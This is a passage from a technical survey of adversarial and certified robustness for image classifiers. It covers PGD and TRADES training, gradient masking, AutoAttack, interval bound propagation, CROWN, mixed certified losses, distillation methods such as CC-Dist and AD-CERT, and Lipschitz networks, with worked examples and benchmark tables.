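They also stated as a corollary that, when several perturbations tie for worst, a small enough step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Suppose two perturbations tie for worst, with parameter gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of size η against the gradient (1, 2) lowers the loss on that perturbation by 5η but raises the loss on the other by 3η, so the worst-case loss goes up however small η is. A step along (−1, 0) lowers both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024)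 traces the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example. Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, collects several perturbations and looks for a combination of their gradients, such as the average (1, 0) here, where a step against it lowers the loss on all of them.

CIFAR-10 measurements in Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* show near-ties rather than exact ties. Different starting points led to perturbations that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. With a near-tie, the gradient at the worst perturbation is formally correct, but a training step of normal length can easily go past the point where another perturbation becomes the worst. In experiments, the new method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common rescaling of values inside a network). PGD still did better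 on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, which Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain. On this evidence, I doubt that the false corollary is what holds adversarial training back.

### Convergence proofs and their assumptions

Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, proved that adversarial training converges when it uses a variant of PGD that takes less computation. This variant computes the full input gradient m times and, after each computation, makes n quick updates that recompute only the first layer's part. Their bound on the average squared length of the worst-case loss's gradient over N training updates has a term that shrinks like 1/√N and an error that remains however long training runs. Part of this error shrinks as the total number of attack steps grows, but another part grows with (n − 1)², so too many quick updates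 can make training worse.

The proof assumes smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so that it has a single peak in the ball. This is hard to reconcile with the measurements of Mądry and colleagues, who found many separate peaks, with the loss dipping on the line between them. The proof also guarantees only a small gradient, which means that training has nearly settled, possibly where the worst-case loss is still high.

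*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* shows that, without such assumptions, alternating between attacking a model and refitting it can fail to converge even for a linear classifier. The case for adversarial training in deep networks therefore rests on experiments.

### TRADES and smoother losses

TRADES, a loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

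L(θ, x, y) + β × [ max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ].

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another, with zero meaning that they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on unperturbed inputs, the second penalises changes in the output within the ball, and β sets the balance between them. Because the second term does not use the correct label, it is closer to the definition of local stability than Mądry and colleagues' objective, and developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

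In the small network, the probability of class A falls from 0.62 at the original input to 0.52 at the attacked point, and the divergence is 0.019. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the loss is 0.47 + 5 × 0.019, or about 0.57. TRADES still relies on an attack to find the perturbation, so it gives no stronger guarantee than PGD training.

Other methods make the loss easier to attack accurately. If γ is the largest departure from the linear approximation anywhere in the ball, then for every permitted δ

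L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + |g·δ| + γ.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) penalises both added terms. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019) penalises the change in the input gradient between x and a nearby point, which measures curvature. When the loss is nearly linear, a few attack steps come close to the maximum. The inequality would be a proof if γ were known, but these methods only estimate γ at the points they try.

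### Three ways training goes wrong

One-step training can collapse. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version with a radius of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

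The network trained on one-step perturbations was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. A true worst-case search could never produce that result, because it can always leave the image unchanged. The attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbations, and the network had learned to exploit this narrow set instead of becoming stable. Developers can detect this failure by running PGD on held-out images during training. At small radii, the loss is often close enough to linear for one-step training to work.

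Gradient masking is a broader failure in which input gradients no longer lead attacks to errors that still exist. Suppose a developer adds a step to the small network that rounds each input coordinate to the nearest 0.1. At a radius of 0.3, the original network fails at (0.5, 0.1), where its margin is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1. The rounded network fails at the same point. But rounding makes the output constant around (0.5, 0.4), so the gradient there is zero. A one-step attack from that point does not move, and the margin seems to stay at 0.5.

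One symptom of masking is that a gradient attack on the model does less damage than an attack that uses no gradients or one that uses adversarial examples made on another model. Another is high accuracy at a radius where stability is impossible. Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, but Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can make every image the same grey at that radius. The one-step attack used in the test had missed the model's errors.

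In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on test images. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the parameters that gave the highest accuracy under attack on held-out images. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, link the problem to the loss that the attack maximises. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, illustrates this with a picture of a dog and four classes. One perturbation gives the dog a probability of 0.49 and the cat 0.51, so the model misclassifies the image with a loss of 0.71. Another gives the dog 0.26 and the other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the model still classifies the image correctly, but the loss is 1.35. An attack that maximises the loss therefore selects the second perturbation, even though only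 the first causes an error.

Robey and colleagues instead attack the margin, the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct one's. For each wrong class, their method looks for the perturbation that makes this margin largest, and it trains on the most successful of these. Their training curves show no robust overfitting, which supports the explanation, although the method also attacks each image once per wrong class, or nine times on CIFAR-10.

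### How AutoAttack looks for false robustness

A model can learn to resist the attack used in training without becoming stable, so, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) advises, evaluators should combine several attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, combines four, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- A version of PGD that maximises the usual loss and adjusts its own step size, so that a poor setting cannot make a model look robust.
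- A second version that tries to reach specific wrong classes, using differences between scores divided by another such difference. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect this measure, whereas it can shrink the gradient of the usual loss to almost nothing.
- An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

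*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. In re-tests there, four defended CIFAR-10 models with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% scored below 1.5% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can miss errors. Adding the MeanSparse operator to a trained network appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. RobustBench's maintainers therefore welcome attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. They also exclude models that use randomness or an optimisation loop to make predictions, because such defences often hinder gradient attacks without making the model more robust.

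### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Mądry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 result, 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, has held up well. After years of stronger attacks, RobustBench lists 44.04% for a model trained with their method. The table shows RobustBench's AutoAttack figures at a radius of 8/255 (TRADES used 0.031, slightly smaller).

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
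|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks differ in size, so the rows do not isolate the effect of each loss. The curvature entry, for example, used a much smaller network than the others. Three entries that focus on fast adversarial training score between 43.2% and 44.8%, so faster training can match the original PGD result.

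The 73.71% was still the best figure on the CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. Much of the progress came from adding training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic ones from image generators. Training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual test radius is 4/255. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that the computation required still limits adversarial training at this scale, and it cut its own attack from ten steps to three. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) instead trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web collection of about a billion images, and beat the previous l-infinity record under AutoAttack by 11.4 percentage points. There are still few strong robust models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*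 (2026) examined the 24 best ImageNet entries on RobustBench as of February 2025, and seven of these consisted of two models, their smaller variants and models built on them.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more compute would solve CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets, a standard image architecture, with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss with a formula whose simplest form is

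loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that remains however large both become. With high-quality images, the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate. With poor images, more of it should go into the model. Earlier record holders had used models that were too large for their data. Following the formula, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, against 70.69% for a 267-million-parameter network trained with the same compute.

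The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, hundreds of millions of times the compute of the record run. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain and assumes the training methods of 2024, but it makes solving the problem by scale alone look impractical.

To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of these 2,629 images invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a clear picture of something else. On the rest of the test set, the model scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%.

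Three raters from the research team are a small sample, and they knew what the study was about. Still, the result suggests that 8/255 is too large a radius for some CIFAR-10 images. When a perturbation changes what one of these images shows, the benchmark counts a model as wrong for changing its answer, and training on the perturbed image with the original label teaches the model to ignore a real change.

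## Training on a proven bound for the worst case

Certified training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a proven upper bound on its worst-case loss. For each training example, an algorithm computes limits on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set and derives the bound from them. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the worst perturbation an attack has found, and the true worst-case loss may be much higher.

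### From a low loss to a proof

Suppose the algorithm shows that the margin is at least M throughout the ball around an example. With two classes, the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) falls as the margin m rises, so the worst-case loss is at most log(1 + e^(−M)). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives the argument for many classes. The algorithm finds a lower limit for the correct class's lead over each other class, then computes the loss from all these limits. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss even if no single input reaches all the limits at once.

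With many classes, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−M1) + e^(−M2) + ...),

with one term for each wrong class. If this is below log 2, or about 0.69, every exponential is below 1, so every limit is positive and no permitted perturbation can change the decision. A training loss below 0.69 on an example is therefore a certificate for that example. (A loss above 0.69 does not rule out a certificate. With ten classes and a limit of 1 for every wrong class, the loss is 1.46, but the example is still certified.)

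These certificates cover only the balls around the training examples. A new image usually lies outside all of them, and the network may be unstable there even if every training image is certified. A low training loss makes a good bound on similar images likely but does not guarantee it, so the developer has to compute the bound again for each test image. After deployment, the correct label is unknown, so the program can instead compute a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over the other classes. If this bound is positive, the prediction is proven stable.

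### The first trainable bounds

Two methods from 2018 showed that networks could be trained on such bounds. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter replaced the graph of each ReLU, which has a kink, with a triangle that contains it. The smallest margin over this larger set is at most the true smallest margin, and finding it is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve reliably. Solving one for every training example would still be too slow, so they used the dual, a companion problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower limit on the margin. A fixed formula can then pick a solution in a single backward pass through the network. If it picks a poor one, the limit is still valid but less precise.

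Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang studied networks with one hidden layer. They bounded how fast the margin could fall as the input changed, multiplied this rate by the radius and subtracted the result from the margin at the original input. The fastest rate depends on which hidden neurons are active, and 100 neurons allow 2^100 combinations. Instead of searching these combinations, they solved a semidefinite program, which optimises over a matrix and gives a rate at least as high as the true maximum.

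In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) note that semidefinite methods work only for smaller networks. They also show how Wong and Kolter's bound fits into a family of linear relaxations, which replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Several teams found the same bound independently, and one of its other names is DeepZ.

### Interval bound propagation

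Interval bound propagation (IBP) is simpler than either method. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and passes them through the network layer by layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the rules in terms of each interval's centre μ and radius r. For an affine layer, which computes Wz + b from its input z, the new values are

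μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU layer turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Training on IBP bounds takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, since each layer has two sets of limits to process.

The small network from the first section has the margin ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.3. At the input (0.5, 0.4) with a radius of 0.2, IBP works as follows:

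1. The first neuron's input has centre 0.9 and radius 0.4, so it lies in [0.5, 1.3].
2. The second neuron's input has centre 0.1 and radius 0.4, so it lies in [−0.3, 0.5].
3. After the ReLUs, the intervals are [0.5, 1.3] and [0, 0.5].
4. The margin is at least 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.3.

Because −0.3 is negative, IBP does not prove that the network is stable. It does not prove instability either, because the calculation combines values that cannot occur together. The first neuron is lowest at (0.3, 0.2) and the second is highest at (0.7, 0.2), but IBP ignores that both depend on the same x1. At a radius ε, its lower limit for this network is 0.5 − 4ε, so it proves stability for every radius below 0.125.

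Training can change the network until the limit is positive. Suppose the four weights of the hidden neurons and the constant 0.3 are trainable, the learning rate is 0.1 and the loss uses the IBP limit. The limit can be written as

0.3·w11 + 0.2·w12 − 0.7·w21 − 0.2·w22 − c,

where w11 and w12 are the first neuron's weights, w21 and w22 the second's, and c the constant. Four updates raise it from −0.3 to about 0.06, which proves the new network stable on the whole square. In a real run, examples of class B would pull some of these parameters the other way.

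For larger networks, how the last layer enters the calculation also matters. Bounding each score separately and then subtracting the limits ignores that the same neuron can contribute to both scores. De Palma first combines the last layer with the subtraction, so those contributions partly cancel. If a neuron adds 0.9 times its value to the correct score and 0.8 times its value to a wrong one, only 0.1 times its interval enters the bound.

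### CROWN's linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of how neurons depend on the input. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, treats each ReLU according to the limits l and u on its input z:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and its output is exactly z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive, and its output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. Its output lies below the straight line λ(z − l), with slope λ = u/(u − l), and above a second line, which is either 0 or z. CROWN picks z when u is greater than −l and 0 otherwise, which usually leaves less space between the lines.

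CROWN finds a lower limit on the margin by working backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron that raises the margin with its lower line and each neuron that reduces the margin with its upper line. Once it reaches the input, the limit is a linear function of the pixels, so the worst corner of the ball is as easy to find as it is for a linear classifier.

In the small network, the first neuron is always active, so it equals x1 + x2. The second is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 0.5, so λ = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and its output is at most 0.625(x1 − x2 + 0.3). Substituting both gives

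margin ≥ 0.375·x1 + 1.625·x2 − 0.4875.

This is smallest at (0.3, 0.2), where it equals −0.05. The bound is much closer to zero than IBP's −0.3 because x1 and x2 now have the same values in both neurons, but it still does not prove stability. The remaining error comes from the upper line, which gives 0.25 at (0.3, 0.2), where the second neuron's true output is 0.1. Since the attack in the previous section found a margin of 0.1, the true smallest margin lies between −0.05 and 0.1. Splitting the problem into cases by the sign of the second neuron's input would determine whether the model is stable.

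In a deep network, CROWN needs limits on every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, and it finds each set of limits with another backward pass. CROWN-IBP avoids most of this work by computing the hidden limits with IBP and making only one backward pass, from the output. On the small network, CROWN-IBP also gives −0.05, because the hidden neurons come directly after the input, where IBP's intervals are exact.

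### Increasing the radius gradually

Certified training often fails if it starts at the full radius. If every neuron in a layer has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, IBP multiplies the interval radius by up to 10 in that layer, and by up to 1,000 over three such layers. The bounds become so wide that the quickest way to reduce the loss may be to shrink the weights until the network gives nearly the same scores for every image.

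Developers therefore increase ε gradually from zero, which is called a ramp-up. In the small network, the IBP limit is 0.3 at a radius of 0.05 and 0.1 at a radius of 0.1, so training starts with a positive limit and has time to adapt as the radius grows. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original IBP method needed a ramp-up of hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. It also gradually shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the certified loss. CROWN-IBP also moves from its own bounds at the start to plain IBP bounds at the end.

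Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule in 2021 by choosing initial weights that stop the intervals from growing with depth and by adding a penalty on wide intervals early in training. De Palma's runs on CIFAR-10 begin with one epoch of ordinary training and then increase the radius over 80 epochs. The runs last 160 epochs in total for a final radius of 2/255 and 260 for 8/255.

### Combining bounds with attacks

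Pure IBP training produces networks that are easy to certify but often classify clean images poorly. The penalty for wide intervals discourages useful features along with fragile ones. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the penalty by applying IBP to a smaller box around a perturbation that an attack has found. With a box τ times the size of the full ball, the method has three steps:

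1. Find a perturbed input with an attack such as PGD.
2. Move it towards the original input, if necessary, until a box of radius τε around it fits inside the ball.
3. Run IBP on that box and use the resulting loss.

In the small network, the attack ended at (0.5, 0.2). With τ = 0.5, the box has a radius of 0.1, and its centre moves to (0.5, 0.3). The first neuron's input then lies in [0.6, 1.0] and the second's in [0, 0.4], so IBP's lower bound on the margin over the box is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1.

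MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues in 2024, takes a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.

The related method CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss. With α = 0.5, it combines the attack's margin of 0.1 and IBP's margin of −0.3 into −0.1. The table compares these methods on the small network.

| Method | Margin used | Loss | Part of the square covered |
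|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.1 | 0.64 | One point |
| Linear relaxation | −0.05 | 0.72 | All |
| SABR, τ = 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.74 | One quarter |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.74 | None, as it mixes a point with a bound |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | – | 0.75 | None, as it mixes a point with a bound |
| IBP | −0.3 | 0.85 | All |

The SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP losses are not sound bounds. A positive SABR limit would prove the network stable on the small box, but an adversarial example could lie elsewhere in the ball. The half-size box covers a quarter of the ball in two dimensions, but only one part in 2^3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers. The MTL-IBP loss lies between a lower and an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and can be above or below the true value. With α = 0.01, it is 0.65 for the small network. A loss below 0.69 would certify the network if it were a true upper bound,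 but the IBP limit is −0.3, which does not prove the network stable.

The training loss does not have to prove robustness, because developers certify each test image over the full ball with a separate verifier after training. The reported certified accuracy is therefore still sound. De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if a parameter can move it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are all expressive in this sense. The best setting of the parameter depends strongly on the radius. For CIFAR-10, De Palma's 2026 experiments use a SABR box with 1% of the full radius at 2/255 but 70% at 8/255.

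Networks trained with the mixed losses take longer to certify. A network trained on IBP alone can often be certified with IBP in about the time of two ordinary predictions. The mixed losses rely on a stronger verifier that splits the problem into cases, and De Palma allows it up to 600 seconds per image. De Palma acknowledges that this is too slow for certifying each prediction in a real-time system.

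### Why looser bounds can train better networks

IBP gives the loosest bounds of these methods. Jovanović and colleagues tested whether tighter relaxations produce better networks by training the same convolutional network with each of five relaxations on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.3. They certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. To measure a relaxation's tightness, they used it to certify an ordinarily trained network at a range of radii and took the area under the resulting curve, so a higher number means tighter bounds.

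| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bound alone | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

It is especially puzzling that hBox scores lower than IBP. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact relations for the rest, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. The lower score must come from the difficulty of finding good parameters.

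The first of the two difficulties they identify is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. An example is the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x and the weight w are both between −1 and 1. The smallest output is always 1, which is the bound IBP gives. For w ≤ 0, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU and also gives 1. As soon as w is positive, CROWN switches to the line z = x + w, and its bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient just before the jump is zero, so it doesn't indicate to gradient descent that the bound is about to drop.

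The other difficulty is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ, however deep the network is. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable neuron, and later layers combine these fractions. With two hidden layers of M neurons each, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 6M², or 60,000 if M = 100. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

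The pattern also appeared on other image sets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 29.0%, the CROWN-IBP bound 24.3%, DeepZ 22.8% and hBox 20.0%, while CROWN ran out of memory. The one exception among the networks tested was a fully connected network on a collection of clothing images, which reached 41.1% when trained with the CROWN-IBP bound and 40.4% with IBP.

Tightness still matters when the other properties stay the same. When Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals by a fixed amount before every ReLU, certified accuracy on digits fell from 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 to 80.0% with a widening of 1 and 13.4% with a widening of 5. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and no repaired version beat IBP. These experiments make their explanation plausible but don't show how much each property contributes, because the relaxations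 differ in several ways at once.

Melis and colleagues cite evidence that training with IBP makes IBP's bounds tighter on the resulting network, while training with other relaxations does not. Comparing relaxations on an ordinarily trained network therefore exaggerates IBP's disadvantage. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts the explanation based on discontinuity and sensitivity, and tries to make training with tight bounds work by smoothing the loss instead of loosening the relaxation.

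### What interval analysis can and cannot prove

Even with a perfect optimiser, IBP could not prove stability in every case where it is achievable. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in the other. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be correct and stable around each point for every radius below 1.

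The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that interval. On the interval from −r to r, interval bound propagation (IBP) allows both ReLUs to reach r at once, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. IBP therefore proves that the sign of f is stable around x = 0 only for radii below 0.5, half of the true range.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any shape closes this gap completely. A network that is correct at every radius below 1 must output exactly 0 at both −1 and 1, where the classes meet. They show that whenever a network gives the same output at two different points, there is a smaller interval strictly between them for which IBP's output range still includes that output. Since that output is 0 here, IBP cannot prove that the network's output is positive on the smaller interval. That interval lies inside a ball of radius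 less than 1 around the middle point, so IBP cannot certify that ball either.

The theorem rules out certifying a network at every radius below 1 at once, but it leaves open certifying one at a single fixed radius, such as 0.9. For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit at fixed radii. If points on a line are spaced 2 apart and alternate in class, IBP cannot certify any such network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them at radius α, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At radius 0.5, for example, IBP cannot certify nine points. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any number of these points stably, so the limit comes from IBP.

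Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that a ReLU network with more layers can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, with IBP bounds that are also as close as desired to the function's true range. So if the balls around images of different classes do not touch, some network exists that IBP can certify on all of them. This network could be enormous, and training is not guaranteed to find it.

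Mirman and colleagues offer the limits they prove as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between certified accuracy, then about 60% at radius 2/255, and ordinary accuracy, above 95%. The three-point theorem supports this only weakly, because it concerns radii arbitrarily close to the point where the balls touch, while benchmarks use a fixed radius. The limit for one hidden layer is more relevant in principle, but the benchmark networks are deeper. Difficult optimisation and limited network size seem more likely causes.

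### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The best recent results come from combining certified training with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones on both clean and attacked images, but verifiers can prove little about them. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained teacher, so that the student gains some of its accuracy while IBP keeps the student certifiable. Both methods use a seven-layer convolutional network for the teacher and the student.

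De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. The loss has two parts. One is the CC-IBP loss, and the other measures how far the student's features can move from the teacher's:

1. Run the teacher on the unperturbed image and record its features.
2. Run the student on the attacked image, and use IBP to find limits on the student's features over the whole ball.
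3. For each feature, shrink the IBP interval towards the attacked value, with the same α as in CC-IBP.
4. Take the end of the shrunken interval that lies further from the teacher's value, and square the distance.
5. Add up the squares, multiply the sum by 5 divided by the number of features, and add the result to the CC-IBP loss.

For example, suppose a teacher's feature is 1.0, the student's value under attack is 0.8 and the IBP interval is [0.2, 1.8]. With α = 0.5, the interval shrinks to [0.5, 1.3]. Its lower end is further from 1.0, so this feature contributes 0.25 before the multiplication.

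Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, uses the teacher's output probabilities and keeps the teacher out of the IBP calculation. Its loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α × IBP loss,

where KL is the same measure of distance between probabilities as in TRADES. The first term replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so it rewards ever larger margins. Imitation has a finite target. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the student matches it when the scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

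The next table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet contains 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The AD-CERT figures are from Melis and colleagues, and the others are from De Palma's comparison of the best published results for each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06 / 56.18 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
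| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 53.97 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 79.89 / 63.28 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 38.68 / 25.85 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

CC-Dist has the highest clean accuracy in every column and AD-CERT the highest certified accuracy. The gains over plain IBP are large at small radii, but at 8/255 more elaborate methods have added less than one percentage point of certified accuracy. Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change do better at that radius.

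De Palma also trained CC-Dist and CC-IBP six times each in the same code, which isolates the effect of the teacher. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, adding the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but certified accuracy hardly changed, going from 34.89% to 35.05%.

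The ranking of the two distillation methods is less certain. Melis and colleagues retrained both with the same teacher, settings and verifier:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist, retrained | 81.04 / 59.80 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 43.79 / 23.57 |
| AD-CERT, retrained | 79.21 / 65.20 | 53.49 / 35.60 | 41.38 / 27.68 |

Under shared settings, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points, mostly because the retrained CC-Dist scored well below De Palma's result. Those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, apart from one on TinyImageNet, and Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning might help CC-Dist. The evidence for AD-CERT is strongest at 8/255, where its three runs averaged 35.78%, compared with 34.68% for the retrained CC-Dist and 35.05% across De Palma's six runs. AD-CERT has no repeated runs on the other two benchmarks.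 Kaulen and colleagues' re-tuning of earlier methods is another reason for caution about leads of less than a point.

Training a network to be certifiable still lowers its accuracy, as a comparison with the teachers shows. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 classified 78.16% of clean images correctly and withstood AutoAttack on 41.62%, but the verifier certified none of the first 500 test images. Its student classified only 55.13% of clean images correctly and withstood AutoAttack on 36.80%. At 2/255, the teacher classified 88.23% of clean images correctly, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of 500 images, compared with 64.4% for the student.

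Certifying the student can take longer than training it. On part of one data-centre graphics processor, Melis and colleagues needed about seven hours to train AD-CERT for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and about three days to certify the test set. At 8/255, training took a little over four hours and certification took about ten hours.

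## Building networks whose output cannot change quickly

Certifying a network with a separate verifier can take days, as it did for AD-CERT. A Lipschitz network does not need a verifier because its design limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. An ordinary prediction and one division give a certified radius.

### A certificate from one division

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the margin m has Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, a perturbation δ can lower it by at most L‖δ‖:

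m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m(x)/L, so the decision cannot change within that distance. An upper bound on L also works but gives a smaller radius. Since L is the same for every input, the developer computes it only once, after training.

With many classes, developers usually know a constant L for the whole list of scores instead of for each margin. A perturbation of size r then moves the list by an l2 distance of at most Lr. If the correct score falls by a and a rival score rises by b, a² + b² is at most (Lr)². The sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2·Lr. The certified radius is therefore

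m(x)/(√2·L).

Brau and colleagues give the version for other norms. In the l-infinity norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2.

A large margin does not guarantee a large certified radius, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

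### Multiplying the layer constants

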